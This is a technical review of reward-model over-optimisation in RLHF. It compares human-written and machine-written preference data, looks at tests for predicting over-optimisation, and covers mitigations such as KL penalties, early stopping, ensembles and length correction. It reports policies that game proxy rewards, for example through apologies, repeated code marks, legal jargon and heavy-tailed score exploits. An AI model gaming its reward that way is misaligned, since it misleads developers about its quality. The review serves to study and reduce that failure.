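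In *Nemotron-Cascade*, prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. Leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered scores on a mathematics competition test by 2%. A comparison of human-written and machine-written pairs would therefore need to use the same prompts for both.

An older result from Anthropic also fits the hypothesis. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that RLHF tended to improve large models' results on standard tests and worsen small models' results. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the preference pairs came from models with 52 billion parameters. But small models differ from large ones in many other ways.

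Experiments with DPO vary the source of the pairs more often, with mixed results:

- *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B on another model's pairs. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative, whereas the model's own pairs brought improvements in 10 of 14 settings.
- *InCo-DPO* (2025) found that pairs from a much stronger Qwen model were better than the policy's own for a base version of Mistral, but worse for versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 that already had instruction training.
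- *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own pairs help mainly on tasks with a correct answer, such as mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended writing.

These results show which pairs are good for training a policy with DPO. DPO trains no separate reward model, so they don't measure when a reward model's scores stop tracking quality.

Lambert recommends collecting pairs from the current family of models, and ideally from the latest checkpoint. Few outsiders can study how well this works with human judges. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data.

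### From human-written to machine-written text

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, make the closest comparison that includes human-written pairs. They trained a reward model on each of five datasets, then used PPO to optimise the same 13-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. Four of the datasets had 60,908 pairs each, and the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had 20,465. The last column gives the policy's average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before PPO, that average was 56.8.

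| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who judged | Average after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | forum users | forum users | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | language models | people | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | language models | people | 57.9 |
| Nectar | language models | language model | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | language models | language model | 62.2 |

The human-written dataset ranks between the two machine-written datasets labelled by people, which gives little reason to think human authorship is a serious handicap. UltraFeedback's lead could come from its labels, since language models judged its responses on several separate qualities. The datasets also differ in their prompts. Ivison and colleagues report one result per dataset, so a reward model that failed early and one that never helped much would look the same.

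Other cases suggest that the source may matter. The reward model that Rosset and colleagues trained on upvotes scored ChatGPT's answers too low, so its errors did grow when the author changed. But a policy gains nothing from such responses, and over-optimisation requires ones that score too high and that training can make more common. StackLLaMA's repeated code marks fit that description, and its reward model had trained only on forum answers. OpenAssistant's smaller Pythia reward model, whose training data probably included many Reddit comments, was the only one of four to leave a policy worse at primary-school mathematics than random sampling. Neither of the last two cases has a matching reward model trained on machine-written pairs for comparison.

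None of these experiments tracks gold reward while optimising policies against reward models that differ only in whether humans or machines wrote their training pairs.

### Over-optimisation without a change of author

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on machine-written pairs, mostly from the policy's own starting model, and gold reward still rose and then fell. The same happened in Wolf and colleagues' first round, where the starting policy had written every training pair. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require a change from human-written to machine-written text, though such a change could make the decline start sooner.

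These results are compatible with the broader hypothesis about distance from the training text, because optimisation soon favours responses that were rare at the start. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the scores of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After training with a KL penalty and β of 0.1, about 63% of the policy's responses have scores that were in the top tenth before training, although the KL divergence is only 1.3 nats.

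Most of the starting policy's pairs therefore train the reward model on responses that the trained policy seldom gives. In the same analysis, a proxy that reverses the order of the best responses looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly comes close to the best possible result at a moderate KL divergence. Pairs written by a skilled human could in principle be more useful than the policy's own, if the reward model learned what made them good and not just how they differ in style.

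### An experiment to isolate authorship

A direct test would start with one set of prompts, say 20,000, and collect two responses to each from people, two from an older language model and two from the policy's starting model. The same judges would label all three sets. Both responses in a pair would come from the same source, so a constant preference among the judges for machine-written text would not affect which one they chose. The researchers would also select pairs so that the differences in quality and length within pairs were similar across the sets, because otherwise one source might provide easier comparisons.

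They would then train several reward models on each set, using the same base network and number of pairs. Several are needed because Coste and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical data with different random seeds over-optimised to different degrees. The researchers could equalise accuracy by stopping each model's training when it reached the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the policy's starting model. Adding wrong labels to the better sets would be a poor alternative, because label noise itself affects over-optimisation.

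Finally, the researchers would optimise copies of one policy against each reward model and have people judge their responses at fixed KL divergences, such as 5, 10, 20 and 50 nats. Comparing quality at these points is more reliable than locating each curve's peak, because the curves are nearly flat around their peaks. If results varied between reward models with a standard deviation of 0.1 points of gold reward, eight reward models per source would give a standard error of 0.05 for the difference between two sources.

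At each KL divergence, the researchers would also test the reward models on new pairs from the current policy. If authorship matters as the hypothesis predicts, the reward models trained on human-written pairs would lose accuracy fastest, and the quality of their policies' responses would fall first. If all three groups lost accuracy at the same rate, the change in the policy during training would be enough to explain the decline. A second comparison, without equalising accuracy at the start, would measure the full practical disadvantage of using human-written pairs, including any errors the reward models make before optimisation begins.

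## How can over-optimisation be predicted and reduced?

Measuring over-optimisation directly is slow. When Kim and colleagues measured it in 2025 for 14 open reward models on mathematics problems, each reward model required more than 500,000 model calls. Developers would rather use a faster test to choose a reward model, and the usual one is accuracy on held-out preference pairs.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is a weak guide

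Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but optimisation makes some errors far more common than they were in the test. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two have a probability of 49% each and true values of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true value of 0.4. The score gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to an irrelevant feature.

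If only the third response has the feature, with a value of 1, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the third response, which is the worst, scores highest. The reward model still orders 92% of pairs correctly because the third response rarely appears. Training with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 raises the average true value from 0.74 to 0.82. At β = 0.02, the average falls to 0.47 because the policy gives the third response 86% of the time.

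Real reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy, each with a different language model as the judge. The judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily under both, but one policy's performance collapsed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results was negative among the top reward models.

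Kim and colleagues looked for a better test for predicting over-optimisation. They ran best-of-n up to 1,024 samples (5.9 nats) and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. They measured over-optimisation as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. Both fitted curves start at zero, so a constant score offset doesn't affect the measure. They then built 16 small benchmarks and checked how well each predicted this measure across the 14 reward models. The table shows results for seven of the benchmarks, with correct answers as the gold reward and a Mistral-based policy. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction.

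| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one by a person | one by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| one by a person | one by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| the person's, rewritten by GPT-4o | one by GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 |
| the person's, rewritten by GPT-4o | one by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| the person's, rewritten by GPT-4o | one GPT-4o solution in three styles | 0.21 |
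| the person's, rewritten by GPT-4o | three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| three by randomly chosen models | three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

With only 14 reward models, an r² below about 0.28 could easily arise by chance. None of the benchmarks with human-written solutions got above 0.29, so RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which have the same design as the first row, are almost no use for predicting over-optimisation. Rewriting the human solutions raised r² substantially when the incorrect solutions came from varied models. The rewriting changed the solutions' style but also increased their average length from 219 tokens to 407, so the improvement could come from either.

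The benchmark that best predicted over-optimisation had an r² of 0.74 with PPO performance, while some benchmarks that tracked over-optimisation less closely exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend using their measure of over-optimisation to check a benchmark, but advise against designing a benchmark to maximise it.

*RewardBench 2* scores predict best-of-n results well, but they distinguish bad reward models from adequate ones better than adequate ones from good ones. When the reward model and the policy started from the same model and used the same prompts, reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality after PPO. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model. *RM-Bench* also reports that its scores track best-of-n gains in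 code and mathematics.

According to the slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, collecting more responses per prompt improves a test set more than spending the same money on more prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each wrongly ordered pair by how much harm the error would do in training, since some errors are harmless or even useful. This weighted accuracy usually predicted policy performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

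### Forecasting the gain from human ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* takes a different approach, called PACE. It forecasts how much human ratings will improve before anyone optimises against the proxy:

gain ≈ A·√d + B·d.

Here d is the KL divergence, whereas Gao and colleagues used d for its square root. After adjusting for this difference in notation, the formula has the same form as their best-of-n curve, with A in place of a and B in place of −b. They found this form by trial, while PACE derives it for small d from the policy that maximises score under a KL penalty.

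Let q be a response's human rating minus the average rating, and z its score in standard deviations from the average score. Then

A = √2 · average(q·z),

B = average(q·z²) − ⅔ · average(q·z) · average(z³).

A measures how closely ratings follow scores. B is negative when gains shrink as optimisation moves towards high-scoring responses. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, A is 0.71. If B is −0.3, the forecast at 0.1 nats is 0.22 − 0.03 = 0.19 points.

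This formula peaks at 1.4 nats, but that isn't a reliable estimate of where quality peaks, because most forecasts were checked only up to 0.10 nats and a few up to 0.20. Even best-of-2 is normally about 0.19 nats, near the top of that range. PACE can indicate whether gentle optimisation will help and whether the gains are already shrinking, but it can't locate the point at which quality starts to fall.

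Within that range, it works well on a fixed set of items. In one test, one person's ratings of summaries served as the proxy and other people's ratings as the true quality. The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the summaries and forecast the gain on the rest. At 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.215 points, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 for a forecast using A alone.

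The forecast was less accurate when a policy was trained. The researchers used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 968 pairs labelled by a Skywork reward model, which was the proxy. OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, left unchanged, stood in for true quality. The policy gained about 0.021 points on DeBERTa's scores, compared with a forecast of about 0.038, so the error was nearly as large as the gain. Since OpenAssistant's DeBERTa models matched people's choices only 61% to 72% of the time on web answers and summaries, this test provides little evidence about human judgement.

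The rated summaries, translations and stories came from automatic systems, though humans may have written some of the translations. PACE has not shown that ratings of machine-written text can predict gains on human-written text, or the reverse.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits good changes to the policy as well as bad ones. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with a single proxy reward model and noisy labels, eliminating over-optimisation required a β of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse than one trained with a weaker penalty.

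The starting point for the penalty also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) split training into stages and compared three options:

- keep β fixed and measure KL divergence from the original model
- do the same, but divide β by the number of the stage
- keep β fixed and measure KL divergence from the policy at the end of the previous stage, which the paper calls a reference reset

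The second beat the first, and the third beat both, even though the second and third have the same ideal solution. Each reset multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β), so i stages multiply it by e^(ir/β), which is the same as dividing β by i from the start. The paper's explanation is that training never fully reaches the ideal solution in practice, and resets keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scored accurately in the previous stage. Ackermann and colleagues also got better results when they measured KL divergence from a recent policy.

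A small KL divergence does not guarantee quality. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained on legal questions became less accurate almost immediately.

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL values may be per-token averages, which is what much training software records. If so, 0.0073 would add up to about 2 nats over a 300-token answer, which is small but not negligible.

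A developer can monitor quality during training and stop when it falls, instead of limiting KL divergence. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a training run after k successive falls in an evaluation score and keeps the checkpoint from before the falls began. This rule depends on an accurate evaluation. If the evaluator shares the reward model's errors, its score will keep rising with the reward, and the rule will not stop the run.

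Noise can also trigger the stopping rule. Suppose that quality is flat and each evaluation adds independent noise. Three falls in a row then require four scores to arrive in descending order, which has a probability of 1/24. Over 20 evaluations, the rule with k = 3 would stop the run a little under half the time. Stopping does no harm if quality really is flat, but the scores of a slowly improving policy would look much the same, so the rule could stop that run too early.

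The policy's hidden states might give a warning of over-optimisation without any quality ratings. In the R2M paper, Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. They compared eight responses that exploited this with eight normal ones, and found that the hidden states were more alike within each group than between the groups. The comparison covered only one kind of exploit, which had already been identified.

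All of these experiments optimised or scored policies, so the text was machine-written.

### When a KL penalty can fail completely

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

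The policy can raise its average score by giving extremely high-scoring responses only rarely. If it gives responses that score above t with probability 1/t, they can add at least 1 point to the average. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the original probability of such responses was 1/t² (a heavy tail) and when it was e^(−t) (a light tail).

| Score t | Share of responses needed | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
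| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

With a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the starting model falls towards zero as t grows. The policy behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so its average quality hardly changes, but its proxy reward rises by one point and could rise by any amount. With a light tail, the same one-point gain requires a KL divergence of up to about 1 nat.

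The same paper also proves that weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the policy as good as one likes if true quality and the error both have light tails, the two are independent, and quality has no upper limit. The paper acknowledges that independence probably doesn't hold in practice. For instance, an error that grows with length isn't independent of quality if quality also depends on length.

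To find out which case applies, they tested two open reward models: OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts generated by a Llama chat model. OpenAssistant's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

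A search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible found one that scored about 1.9 points above the Llama model's average. But the Llama model was so unlikely to produce this sequence that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02 points.

These tests measured scores rather than errors, and neither reward model scored human-written text. OpenAssistant's model scored only random tokens, which are unlike anything a policy or a person would write. Light tails also don't prevent ordinary over-optimisation, which Huang, Block and colleagues observed with the same OpenAssistant reward model.

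### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can show which scores to distrust. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five proxies, which differed only in their random seed, in three ways:

- the mean
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

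Suppose all five give one response a score of 2, while four give another response 1 and the fifth gives it 8. The second response has a higher mean than the first, 2.4 against 2, because of a single high score, but its minimum is lower, 1 against 2. With λ at 0.5, the third method gives 2 for the first response and −1.5 for the second.

In best-of-n with noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score did not. All three ended with a gold reward up to about 75% higher than a single reward model's average, or 30% higher without label noise. With PPO, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score reduced over-optimisation, but needed a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to eliminate it. This penalty was a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it barely reduced quality.

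The minimum and the variance of the reward models' scores make sense only if all the models use the same zero point. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, so a developer has to align the scores first. Otherwise the minimum may just come from whichever model gives the lowest scores overall.

Disagreement can't expose a mistake that every member makes. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of k members has variance

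v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging the scores of five reward models removes 80% of the error variance if their errors are independent, but only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they shared one, but that even the members of the better ensembles had errors in common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving, in which disagreement between reward models was only weakly related to their error. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the models were built on the same language model and were therefore similar.

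*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a single reward model that outputs a probability distribution over scores, and derives the score to optimise from that distribution. One of its two derivations uses distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case among distributions close to the estimated one. When the estimated distribution is a bell curve, this method's standard result is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which gives a theoretical reason for the uncertainty-weighted rule. The method doesn't help if the estimated distribution is narrow but centred on the wrong score.

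Coste and colleagues used only machine-written responses. If all five reward models gave machine-written text the same bonus, it would cause no disagreement between them, so combining them in an ensemble would not remove it.

### Removing the effect of length and format

The simplest correction subtracts points for length, but removing the whole effect goes too far because users tend to prefer longer answers, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, and blind comparisons show that people value those words at 0.2 points. The right correction is then to subtract 0.3 points per 100 words. If human-written answers are 200 words shorter on average, the correction reduces their length disadvantage from 1 point to 0.4.

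This requires measuring what people want from each feature, one at a time. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to avoid that by changing how the reward model computes its score:

score = θ₁·Φ₁ + θ₂·Φ₂ + … ,

where each θ is a feature of the response and each Φ is a weight that applies to all responses. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. The hope is that a few broadly useful features will survive and incidental ones, such as length, will get almost no weight. The model also learns a probability distribution for each feature and weight instead of a fixed value, so noisy labels have less influence.

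They tested it on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or has more formatting. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 for an ordinary reward model and 0.12 for theirs. Accuracy on all of RM-Bench rose only from 57.3% to 60.4%, so recognising a correct answer remained difficult even with most of the length effect gone. In best-of-n sampling, over-optimisation appeared as KL divergence grew with the ordinary reward model, but not with the new one.

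The evidence from human judges is weaker. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers from a Llama policy before and after PPO training against the new reward model. On average they preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31%, and the rest were ties. One expert was more evenly split, at 52% to 42%. The comparison shows only that training helped, not that the new design reduced over-optimisation, because the experts did not compare this policy with one trained against an ordinary reward model. Results on standard tests were mixed. For example, a second policy's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

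RM-Bench's responses and the policies' answers are all machine-written. A method that removes length effects should shrink any offset caused by human-written answers being shorter, but Duan and colleagues didn't test this.

### Training for the worst case

A developer can assume that the scores are wrong by some limited amount, rather than correct particular errors, and choose the policy that performs best despite them. Standard robust optimisation maximises the lowest reward the policy could get under any such error. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. They instead minimise regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the true scores.

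For example, a prompt might have two responses with proxy scores of 2 and 1, and their true values could differ from these scores by up to 2 points in total. If the policy always gives the first response, the worst case is that the second is really worth 3, and the regret is 1. If it gives each response half the time, the worst case is that the first is really worth 4, and the regret is 1.5. The worst-case regret is smallest, at 0.75, when the policy gives the first response 75% of the time.

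Standard robust optimisation would choose an even split here, regardless of which response scored higher, because it assumes that whichever response the policy favours will turn out to be worth 2 points less. Minimising regret also hedges, but it still uses the reward model's ranking.

The researchers turned this into a bonus added to each response's score during training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached.

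| Method | Peak gold reward |
| --- | --- |
| Minimising regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard robust optimisation | 0.79 |

To get a peak of this kind, a developer would have to stop optimising at exactly the right moment, which requires monitoring a gold reward. The method can limit the damage from the reward model's errors, but it doesn't identify where those errors are. The test measured gold rewards on the policies' own responses, so it too used machine-written text.

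### Filtering a dataset that holds both kinds of text

A constant offset does not harm policy training, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses a reward model to select training examples from a mix of human-written and machine-written answers. *RewardBench 2* lists data filtering among the common uses of reward models, though its experiments cover only best-of-n and PPO.

For example, a developer might have four human-written and four machine-written answers and want to keep half. The developer can either apply one threshold of 3.5 to all eight or keep the top half from each source. The third and fourth columns give two possibilities for the answers' true quality.

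| Answer | Score | Quality if machine-written answers get 2 extra points | Quality if every score is correct | One threshold | Top half of each source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | keep | keep |
| Human 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | discard | keep |
| Human 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | discard | discard |
| Human 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | discard | discard |
| Machine 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 | keep | keep |
| Machine 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | keep | keep |
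| Machine 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | keep | discard |
| Machine 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | discard | discard |

If the reward model adds 2 points to machine-written answers, a single threshold for both sources discards a human-written answer of quality 3 and keeps a machine-written one of quality 2. The selected answers have an average quality of 3.25. Ranking answers within each source cancels the offset and raises the average to 3.5.

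If the machine-written answers really are 2 points better, the single threshold is the right method, and the answers it keeps have an average quality of 4.75. Ranking within each source keeps a human-written answer of quality 3 and discards a machine-written one of quality 4, which lowers the average to 4.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which method to use.

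The stricter the filter, the more an offset matters. Suppose the two kinds of answer are equally good and equally numerous, and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the machine-written ones one standard deviation higher. A threshold that keeps half of all answers keeps 31% of the human-written ones and 69% of the machine-written ones. If the threshold keeps only a tenth of all answers, it keeps 2.6% of the human-written ones and 17% of the machine-written ones, so only about one in eight of the answers kept is human-written. In Lee and colleagues' results, the gap for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model is roughly 0.8 to 2.1 standard deviations, although some of that may reflect a real difference in quality.

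The developer can solve this by estimating the offset using blind comparisons of human-written and machine-written answers to the same prompts, then subtracting it from every machine-written score before applying one threshold. In the example, if judges chose the machine-written answer 62% of the time, the developer would subtract about 1.5 of the 2 points.

Developers can also have people rate a sample from each source, estimate what share of each source's answers is good enough, and keep that share, taking the highest-scoring answers first. If 25% of the human-written answers and 75% of the machine-written ones pass, the developer keeps the top-scoring 25% of the human-written answers and the top-scoring 75% of the machine-written ones. This allows for a real difference in quality between the sources without requiring their scores to be comparable.

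Both methods still rely on the reward model to rank answers from the same source. If the model gives extra points for lists, it will favour human-written answers with lists over better ones without them, and subtracting a constant won't change that. OpenAssistant's 6.9-billion-parameter model ranked human-written forum answers poorly in a test by Rosset and colleagues, so a developer should check the ranking of the human-written answers separately before relying on either method.
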